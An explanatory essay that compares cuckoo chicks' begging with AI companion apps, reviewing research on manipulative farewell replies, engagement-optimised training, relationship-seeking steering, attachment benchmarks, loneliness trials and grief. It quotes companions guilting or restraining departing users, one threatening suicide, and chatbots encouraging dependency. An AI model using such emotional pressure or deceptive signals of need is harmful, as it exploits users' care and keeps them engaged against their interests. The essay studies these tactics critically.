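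Cowbirds, the main brood parasites of the Americas, grow up alongside the hosts' chicks. They often get more than their share of the food, possibly because they give a supernormal signal or because they win the competition for each meal. In a 1998 paper, Gabriela Lichtenstein and Spencer Sealy studied brown-headed cowbirds in yellow warbler nests and concluded that competition explained the extra food. The cowbird chick is larger than its nestmates and better placed to take the food. The explanation may differ in other cases, and Davies cites a study of great spotted cuckoos that pointed to supernormal gapes.

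Kilner, Madden and Mark Hauber later found that the hosts' chicks can be useful to a cowbird, because their begging brings more food to the nest and the cowbird takes most of it. A cowbird can thus rely on a real brood for the begging signal that the common cuckoo has to imitate. The common cuckoo is so much larger than its hosts that it would probably starve if it had to share.

If the cuckoo's call were a supernormal stimulus for small birds in general, it should work on species that rarely raise cuckoos. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested this on barn swallows in north-eastern China. They placed a loudspeaker near swallow nests and counted the parents' visits during an hour each of silence, swallow chicks' calls, and calls from cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers, the usual local host.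 In 2023 they added the calls of a cuckoo raised by swallows.

The swallows fed their chicks less during cuckoo calls, which had been expected to increase feeding. Males made fewer visits during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females made fewer visits only during the calls of cuckoos raised by reed warblers.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The swallow calls averaged 65.8 decibels, against 62.3 for the first set of cuckoo calls and 59.5 for the second. Because decibels are logarithmic, the first set had less than half the sound power of the swallow calls, and the second less than a quarter. All the calls in the second set came from one cuckoo chick, which the researchers had recorded on a mobile phone. It was about 20 days old, while the recorded swallow chicks were 11 days old.

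Low volume alone cannot explain why the swallows fed less during cuckoo calls than during silence. But the silent hour always came first, so the parents' behaviour could also have changed as the tests went on. The recordings were played in random order, so the comparison between cuckoo and swallow calls is less affected by this problem, but it is affected by the difference in volume. Females did not feed more during swallow calls than during silence, and males' feeding differed clearly between the two only when the researchers pooled all three years. Because swallow chicks' calls did not reliably increase feeding, the method is a weak test of whether cuckoo calls can. The findings count against a call that works on every species, but they are not strong evidence that cuckoo calls discourage swallows from feeding.

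Some begging calls also work on species they did not evolve to exploit, as the supernormal reading predicts. Tian and colleagues cite a playback experiment in which North American red-winged blackbirds brought more food in response to common cuckoo calls than to the calls of the cowbirds that parasitise them. In another, the calls of a South American cowbird increased feeding both by house wrens, which it parasitises, and by great tits, which it does not.

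A common cuckoo chick calls nearly 19 times as fast as a single reed warbler chick and about one and a half times as fast as a whole brood, but it gets about as much food as a brood would. The call alone can fairly be called exaggerated, but the whole display is better described as well matched to a brood's, because the fast call makes up for the cuckoo having only one gape. The bronze-cuckoo's call is well matched in a stricter sense, since it comes to resemble the calls of a particular host's young.

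The cuckoo chick's begging misleads the warblers about how many chicks they have and whose they are, but the chick really is hungry and needs roughly as much food as its call gets. Its appetite limits how much it can usefully demand. A companion app that tells its user it is lonely has no comparable appetite, so no need of its own would limit how often it asks for company.

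## How companion systems come to send signals of attachment and need

A companion app has no needs of its own, so its signals of need must come from somewhere else. Designers may write affection or neediness into a character. Training may reward replies that users rate highly or that keep them talking. Products that hold users may also survive in the market while others disappear. These explanations are easier to judge after looking at what the apps send and how people respond.

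### What apps say when users leave

The most detailed evidence concerns goodbyes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots rather than just closing the app. They searched three sets of conversations for sixty common farewells. Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with a wellness app called Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, so the most engaged users are the most likely to signal that they are about to leave.

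The researchers then audited six popular apps, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to play the user. After it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, and two people sorted the replies.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
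| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) covers only the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Every conversation was new and short, so the audit can't show how the apps respond to someone who has used the same companion for a year.

The manipulative replies used six tactics. The shares below add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two.

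| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
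| Ignoring the farewell | The character carries on as before | 3% |

Only the replies in the emotional neglect group clearly present the companion as suffering, and they followed about 79 of the 1,000 farewells. Open pleas of need are much rarer than readers might infer from the headline figure, although a reply like "You're leaving already?" can also hint at hurt feelings.

### The case for caregiving capture

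De Freitas later used the audit to support his account of caregiving capture. He lists seven features that could strengthen a bond and uses them to compare AI companions with other things people become attached to. In the table, "yes" means he thinks the companion or other object of attachment has the feature at least in part.

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | People | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
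| Responds to the person | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Seems to understand feelings | | | | yes | yes |
| Available on demand | yes | | yes | | yes |
| Seems to have an inner life | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Affirms the person's feelings | | | | yes | yes |
| Unlikely to judge | | | yes | | yes |
| Prompts the person to give care | | | yes | yes | yes |

The entries in De Freitas's table are his judgements about typical cases, not measurements. He writes that the pull on the caregiving system is largely absent from other attachment targets, but his table also lists it for pets and people. AI companions differ because they combine this pull with availability and conversation. A friend may need comfort but won't always be free to talk, while a dog is usually available but cannot discuss its owner's day.

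According to De Freitas, a user who tries to leave a companion that seems distressed gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need help. He thinks this could explain why some people might see less of their friends, since they would be giving the AI the care they would otherwise give to people. The usual explanations are that the AI satisfies their need for company or spares them the unpredictability of other people. He suggests that adolescents may be especially susceptible to an AI that seems to need care, as may older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after.

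The account makes two predictions, both untested:

- If researchers strengthen users' attachment to a companion, for example through repeated conversations, its displays of distress should keep those users talking for longer.
- Guilt about leaving and a feeling of responsibility for the AI should help explain why its users replace human company with it, even after researchers allow for how much comfort they seek from it.

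### Which emotions keep people talking

De Freitas and his co-authors had already tested how manipulative farewells affect people. In their main experiment, 1,161 adults talked for fifteen minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye or with one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these messages and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

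| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five messages kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out reply kept them longest, adding about 82 seconds, and did not raise their intention to quit. The paper's headline claim of a fourteenfold increase refers to the number of messages users sent after this reply, from a baseline of about a quarter of a message per person. The plea of need kept people for the shortest time of the five and raised their intention to quit almost as much as the message about grabbing the user's arm.

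Participants in the main experiment also rated the anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they felt when Jessie's reply arrived. The researchers then tested whether each message raised an emotion and whether that emotion was associated with staying longer or writing more. Curiosity helped explain all three measures of engagement after the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five of Jessie's messages, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that annoyed people typed a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

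This result counts against caregiving capture, which requires guilt or felt responsibility to be among the causes. The audit and experiments show that apps send signals of need and that these signals delay people, but not that people delay because they want to give care.

The test was weak, however. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot would produce guilt. Their questions covered remorse and wanting to apologise, but not whether people felt responsible for Jessie. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. After the plea of need, 54% of these people replied politely and 21% pushed back. One participant kept reassuring the chatbot while trying to leave, and told it, "You take care of yourself too." That could be care, or just a habit of politeness from human conversation.

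In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. This result doesn't test De Freitas's first prediction, because the message appeals to curiosity and ten extra minutes are unlikely to create an attachment.

Long-term users report guilt. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them shared excerpts from their chats. Some companions claimed to need the user's care or begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

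*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, quotes a user whose companion would suddenly say things like "Don't abandon me" during a cheerful chat. Sometimes the user comforted the companion. At other times the user pressed the button to generate a different reply, then felt bad about erasing the original. Knox and colleagues also cite reports of guilt and shame among Replika users who had deleted or neglected a companion.

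These accounts fit caregiving capture much better than the experiment does. But Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, and such people may be unusually attached. Guilt clearly occurs in some long relationships with AI, but it is unknown how many people feel it or whether it keeps them using the app.

Hiniker and colleagues classify soliciting care as a "relationship-based deceptive pattern", a feature that gets people to serve the product's interests instead of their own by exploiting their impulse to build and tend relationships. Older deceptive patterns, often called dark patterns, include countdown timers that hurry shoppers into buying. Relationship-based patterns also include isolating users from other people and drawing them into arguments. One user complained that arguing with a companion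 quickly used up the free messages, after which they had to pay to continue. Hiniker and colleagues suggest how a company could profit from each pattern, but do not show that any company introduced one for that purpose.

### Where the signals come from

Designers try to write personas that people will find appealing or believable. There is good evidence that companies deliberately make these characters affectionate. Knox and colleagues cite reports that xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, released a character that pushed flirtatious role-play, and that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Chen and Hiniker describe a companion from Nika AI that writes a journal entry about its feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

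The claim that designers write the pleas is still an inference, because none of this evidence shows a company telling a character to plead with a departing user. Flourish, a mental health app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative farewells, which is some indirect support for the claim. Its purpose may explain this, but Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways, and one app cannot show which difference mattered. On Character.AI, another user, rather than the company, may have written a clingy character.

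Training can reward engagement without anyone deciding what a character should say. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Chai, describes such a system. In one version, the chatbot drafted four replies, and a second program, called a reward model, picked the one most likely to keep the user engaged. The reward model was trained on past conversations and, in its simplest form, counted a reply as engaging if the user answered it. The best system made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

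Such a system could easily learn to resist goodbyes. The reward model would score a neutral farewell as a failure because it usually ends the conversation, and "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" as a success because it usually gets an answer. The chatbot would come to favour the second kind of reply, much as a bronze-cuckoo chick keeps the calls that bring food, even if neither the company nor the chick planned it.

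Irvine and his co-authors did not examine farewells, and the audit gives a reason for caution about linking manipulation at farewells to engagement training. Chai had openly trained for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that manipulated users. It may have changed its system in the two years between the studies. Irvine and his co-authors also measured whether users were still returning thirty days later, and selecting for this may remove replies that annoy people.

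*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows that training models on feedback from simulated users can produce harmful, targeted behaviour. The paper also notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do highly harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases suggest that such training may have similar effects on real users, but there are only a handful of them.

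A model may also have learned to plead before it received any feedback. Knox and colleagues list training data as a separate possible cause of harmful traits. Chai trained its chatbot on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue had made it bland, and lovers in fiction often beg each other to stay. A character that grabs the user's arm sounds more like role-play than customer retention. Engagement training might then need only to leave the habit in place. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the tactics they found came from developers' instructions, optimisation or some side effect of training.

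The market selects for revenue, which usually depends on keeping users. This certainly happens inside companies. Chai randomly assigned users to different versions of its chatbot and advanced a version to the thirty-day test only if it lengthened conversations more than the previous best. It is less clear whether competition between companies favours manipulative apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising at the time of the audit, but two of them had the most manipulation of any app and the other had the least after Flourish.

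If the experiments are a good guide, the market should favour curiosity hooks over pleas of need, because the hooks hold people longer and give them less reason to quit. De Freitas says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. But participants in his own study rated the fear-of-missing-out message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they did not mind it enough to say they would leave. They were also judging an imaginary app after reading a single exchange, and real users may behave differently.

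### How much relationship-seeking works best

The farewell experiments tested single messages, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested a model's whole manner over a month. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. They compared five settings on Llama-3.1-70B, from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it intensely warm. A setting of 0 left it unchanged.

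They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions an average of 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones. These ratings peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5, as did attachment to the model, and the ratings fell at +1.

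This limit resembles the gull chicks' weaker response to a very thick rod. But the study didn't compare the model with a human partner, so it can't show that the model drew a stronger response than a person would have. It also measured attachment rather than a wish to look after the model.

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and over the four weeks the two diverged. In the first conversation, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew in every group, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used these versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Neither their emotional nor their social health measurably improved over the month.

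Individual participants differed in ways the averages don't show. About 45% came to like and want the AI more, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less. Kirk and colleagues treat the second pattern as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. If the conversations were also about emotional topics, one more would show it for every 11 people.

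Participants showed modest signs of attachment. Their sadness at parting was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the relationship-seeking versions did not lead to significantly more goodbyes overall.

Companies usually collect users' ratings for training after single conversations, when a relationship-seeking model has its greatest advantage. Because its appeal fades, these ratings overstate how much people will like it later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models have become more sociable. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about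 0.28, not far below the setting with the strongest pull. The study did not test what caused the rise.

### How general assistants respond

Benchmarks have begun to measure similar behaviour in general-purpose assistants. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) defined behaviours found in posts by people who described ChatGPT as a companion, and had three language models generate 368 messages showing those behaviours. In one, the user thanks the AI for being the only one who truly understands them. The researchers sent the messages to four other models and had another model judge the replies.

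All four models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries, Google's Gemma-3 most often and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Gemma-3 answered a grateful user, "It really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship. But when users revealed distress or loneliness, Claude set fewer boundaries than Phi-4 or OpenAI's o3-mini. In a later version of the benchmark, which added newer OpenAI models, encouraging replies were again more common than replies that set boundaries.

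A single reply can't show how a relationship develops, so *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, all free to use in April 2026, in 800 conversations of up to twelve exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4 played users who became steadily more attached. The same model and GPT-5.2 judged each reply on a scale from 0 (setting a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment).

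According to the Claude judge, six of the eight models became significantly more encouraging when the simulated user pressed hardest. The exceptions were both Anthropic models. One reply from Grok 4.1 Fast was, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Average scores across all conversations, including ordinary ones, ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model, so even the highest was close to neutral. But under the strongest pressure, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash passed 1.5 by the twelfth exchange.

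The size of these differences depends on the judge. The highest average was about seven times the lowest in Claude's scores but only 2.4 times in GPT-5.2's, which showed a significant rise in four models instead of six. The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, so it is unlikely that Claude's judging alone put Anthropic's models at the bottom. Models from the same company scored similarly whatever their size, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that companies' training choices matter more than model size.

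In both benchmarks, the user brings up the attachment and the model accepts or resists it, so the results provide little evidence about whether an assistant would be the first to claim a need. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because its criteria include whether a model expresses longing, claims to have feelings or asks the user to come back.

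### Where the cuckoo parallel breaks

Unlike a cuckoo chick begging from warblers, a company can foresee the harm its product's pleas may do and decide to reduce them. Flourish shows that an app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which studies teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, advises that an AI should not express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. De Freitas would also remove the simulated distress, but keep the warmth and constant availability. The audit could not establish whether designers knew how often their characters pleaded. Designers who have since read it do know, so keeping the pleas would be a deliberate choice, unlike the natural selection that produced the chick's begging.

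Products also change much faster than cuckoos. Chai could compare two versions of its chatbot after about twelve hours of use and measure their effect on retention within a month, whereas a new begging call takes generations to spread through a cuckoo population. The same speed lets a company remove a harmful signal in its next update.

A companion can also fit its signals to one person. The common cuckoo's call works on small birds in general, while a bronze-cuckoo's comes to suit the species that is feeding it. An app can draw on what a user has confided, such as a fear of abandoning people. There is little evidence so far that memory alone makes the bond stronger. Kirk and colleagues gave some of their models access to each participant's earlier conversations. Participants noticed, but it had almost no effect on how much they liked the AI or how attached they became. Those models had not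 learned to use their memory to keep people talking, and a companion trained to do so might have a stronger effect.

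## What users gain and lose

False signals that hold a user's attention are exploitation only if the user ends up worse off. Biologists who study brood parasites also have to determine by counting whether the hosts end up worse off, because even a cuckoo chick may sometimes do its hosts no harm.

### Cuckoos that may help crows

The great spotted cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of magpies and carrion crows. Its chick grows up beside the hosts' young instead of throwing them out, and it releases a foul-smelling fluid when it is grabbed. Daniela Canestrari and her colleagues, who had followed carrion crows in northern Spain for 16 years, proposed in 2014 that this fluid repels predators and so protects the young crows too. Among nests where eggs had hatched, they found two opposite effects.

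| | With a cuckoo chick | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Nests that raised at least one crow | 76% | 54% |
| Crows raised in each successful nest | 2.07 | 2.56 |
| Crows raised per nest, including failures | 1.58 | 1.38 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. Successful nests with a cuckoo raised about half a crow fewer than those without, but nests with a cuckoo were more likely to succeed. The overall difference was small enough to be due to chance. On these figures, a cuckoo makes up for the lost crows only if it raises a nest's chance of success by about a quarter, for example from 54% to 67%.

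Cuckoos might choose nests with better parents, so the researchers also moved cuckoo chicks between nests. Of the 14 nests that received a cuckoo, 71% raised a crow, compared with 38% of untouched nests without a cuckoo. Of the 16 nests that lost their cuckoo, 31% raised a crow, compared with 61% of those that kept theirs. Both groups of altered nests were small.

Soler, de Neve and colleagues (2017), in *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect*, looked for the same benefit in records of 736 magpie nests and 120 crow nests in southern Spain and found none. Once the eggs had hatched, predators raided nests with and without cuckoos at similar rates, and adding a cuckoo chick to crow nests made no difference. Soler and colleagues also doubted the proposed mechanism, because the chick releases its fluid only when a predator grabs it, and by then the predator may have eaten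 the young crows.

Canestrari, Bolopo and colleagues replied in *Formal comment to Soler et al* (2017) that predators had raided only 7 of 66 crow nests at that stage in the southern study, too few to reveal any protection. The magpies' main predator there was the carrion crow, which the fluid deters least. In Canestrari and colleagues' own data, a cuckoo chick was an advantage only in years when more than about 65% of nests failed. Both groups accept that the outcome may depend on local conditions, so a chick that begs in the same way could harm its hosts in one place and help them in another.

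### What counts as a parasite

In ScienceAlert, the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argue that smartphones are parasites at least some of the time. They define a parasite as a species that gains from living closely with another, its host, while harming it. Phones began as a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, because they helped people keep in touch and find their way. Popular apps then came to serve companies and advertisers more than users, who lose sleep, feel low and have weaker offline relationships. Relationships between animals can also shift from mutualism to parasitism. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish but sometimes bites the fish too.

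This definition is too broad if taken literally. Feeding a cuckoo always takes effort from crows, even if its presence saves the nest, so the test has to be whether the host is worse off overall. *Definitions of parasitism and parasites*, a review of how biologists use these terms, treats harm to the host as the most important criterion but notes that biologists often contradict one another about what counts as damage.

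The same review describes parasitism as a bodily relationship between individuals of different species. A chatbot has no body and belongs to no species. The company that profits from it is made up of people, so its exploitation of users happens within one species and doesn't fit the definition either. Companion AI can therefore be a parasite only by analogy, and the part of the definition worth keeping is that the host ends up worse off overall.

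A company's benefit shows up in its revenue, but a user's loss is harder to establish because it depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Someone who talks to Replika at night might instead have phoned a friend, watched television or lain awake, and the loss could be different in each case.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared a companion with several of these alternatives. Participants recruited online each spent 15 minutes on an assigned activity. Some chatted with an AI companion, some with another participant, and some with an AI described to them as a person. Others watched YouTube or sat alone without a device. Participants rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after the activity.

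| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion relieved loneliness about as much as a person did, though that person was a stranger who was also paid to take part. The small drop after YouTube could have been due to chance. The table excludes about half of the 601 people recruited, who failed a question about the instructions, but including them did not change the findings. The third row is less reliable than the others because the researchers kept only the 37% of that group who believed they were talking to a human, and those people may have been unusual.

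A later experiment with 1,381 people tested which feature of a companion brings relief. Everyone talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4, but its instructions varied. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1. A chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion did not lower it. The researchers assigned people at random, so the companion's manner is the likely cause of the extra relief.

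Participants also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard. The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. De Freitas and his co-authors conclude that feeling heard explains more of the relief than the chatbot's competence does. This conclusion is less certain than the main result because they did not randomise how heard participants felt. People who felt less lonely for some other reason may have rated the chatbot higher.

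### Whether the relief lasts

In another of these experiments, 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of about 6 points after each day's chat. It also declined gradually over the week in both groups, so the chats probably did not cause that decline. De Freitas has since described the benefit as acute rather than durable, because it does not build up from one session to the next.

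A trial at the University of British Columbia ran for longer and compared a chatbot with a better alternative than filling in a survey. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the psychologists Ruo-Ning Li and Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues recruited 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

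Only the students who had texted another student became less lonely. Those who had talked to Sam were as lonely as those who had kept a journal, although they reported less negative mood after a chat than the journal group did after writing. Both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*), so a difference in the amount of conversation is unlikely to explain the result.

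The trial still favoured the human partners, because those students had met briefly in person before it began. A third of them exchanged contact details at the end, so a partner could also lead to further company on campus. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most participants were not very lonely at the start, and Dunn thinks companions might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults. Few app users have a fellow student who has agreed to text them every day, so the trial is weaker evidence of what they lose than of what a companion fails to replace.

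Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner, even though Sam expressed more than the human partners did. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, because giving makes them feel that they matter. If she is right, a companion that seems to need looking after might relieve loneliness better than Sam did. The simulated distress that De Freitas treats as a trap could then benefit some users, even though their support helps nobody. None of these trials tested this.

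Two longer trials had mixed results. In a six-week trial that De Freitas co-authored, students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who had no app. The comparison group was given nothing else to do, so the benefit could have come from taking part in any well-meant programme. In a three-week trial by Guingrich and Graziano, which De Freitas also summarises, 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day. The chats had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

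In these trials, AI companions tended to help more than doing nothing, no more than journaling or word games over several weeks, and less than regular contact with a person. The trials support a short-lived benefit but offer little evidence of a lasting one, and they do not show that companions make people lonelier.

### The search for harm

Researchers have had trouble isolating harm in trials designed to detect it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers varied whether people typed or used one of two kinds of voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The assigned conditions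 had no significant effect on any of the four.

This result does not show that chatbots are harmless, because everyone in the trial used one. If text and voice were equally bad for people, the comparison would show no difference. De Freitas likewise criticizes the trial for lacking a group without AI. Such a trial also cannot show that heavy use is harmful if participants choose how much to talk, because random assignment supports only comparisons between conditions, not between heavier and lighter users. Heavy users might do worse because of the chatbot, or they might use it more because they were already doing badly.

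Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can follow ordinary use for longer. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes it as an exploratory study that surveyed participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times.

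Researchers can use repeated surveys to test whether a rise in chatbot use comes before a rise in loneliness or after it. Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but found no significant effect of chatbot use on connection.

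The order of events rules out some explanations but not all. If someone moves to a new city in spring, starts talking to a chatbot a few weeks later and feels isolated by autumn, the move may have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness. Folk told 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could affect both. He still thought the pattern was "suggestive of a negative feedback loop" and compared chatbots to junk food because they are pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human company.

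Folk's comparison would fit the trial with Sam, in which students felt better after a chat and were no less lonely two weeks later. But the trial found no increase in loneliness, so it supports only half of the loop. The other half requires people to give up human company for the chatbot. In the Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, which De Freitas summarises, a third said they had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation. The survey doesn't show whether they had fewer serious conversations with people as a result. Some may have had more, since 18% used companions to practise social interactions.

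Users with few friends may be the most at risk. For a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Yutong Zhang and others in Diyi Yang's Stanford laboratory studied 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being.

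An association between confiding in a chatbot and feeling worse cannot show which came first. A person going through a divorce has more to confide than someone having an ordinary month, and is probably unhappier. This kind of evidence therefore can't establish the headline about worsening loneliness. But the finding counts against assuming that isolated people gain the most. Dunn's suggestion about older adults and the Stanford result point in different directions, and a trial that recruited isolated people could help decide between them.

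Trials provide the strongest evidence about the effects of companion AI, but their participants are the least like committed users. They mostly recruit people who had not sought out a companion, give them an unfamiliar one and follow them for weeks. Surveys reach people who chose their companions and may have kept them for years, but it is hard to separate the effects of the companion from whatever led people to choose it.

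Averages can also hide rare outcomes that matter more than a few points on a loneliness scale. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 student Replika users in which 30 volunteered that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of intensive conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The suit alleges that the design encouraged emotional dependency and lacked adequate safeguards. Nobody can know what would have happened to any of these people without the apps, and a trial of a few hundred people would be unlikely to detect either effect.

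### Grief when a companion changes

Users can also lose the companion itself. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, and users described their companions as cold or "lobotomized". When another app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, some of its users held digital funerals.

According to De Freitas's summary of *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), he, Castelo and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after Replika's change, and from before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes were followed by more negative posts, but the reaction to Replika's included more sadness and signs of poor mental health. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show such signs and to want the old version back.

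These posts might show only that customers were annoyed to lose a feature they liked. To test this, the researchers asked Replika users how disappointed they would be to lose various things, and how much they would mourn them. The list included their companion, a favourite app or brand, a game character, a voice assistant, a car and a pet. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing the companion than the other products, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else on the list except a pet. People are not always good at predicting their feelings, so this is weaker evidence than actual grief, but it suggests that users felt more than annoyance at losing a feature.

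The way a relationship ends seems to affect how people cope. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied endings in posts from five Reddit communities about relationships with AI. About 10% of a random sample of 500 posts discussed an ending or a serious disruption. Intense grief tended to occur among people who saw their companion as very human. Those who thought a change might be reversible often got stuck trying to restore the old personality, while people who had chosen to leave showed a greater sense of closure.

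Leaving by choice could still hurt. One married man deleted an app in which he played a prince protected by a female knight, because he was spending more and more time on it. He wrote that he felt broken even though he knew she was "just lines of code". People who post in such communities are probably more attached than most users, so their accounts illustrate grief over a companion without establishing how common it is.

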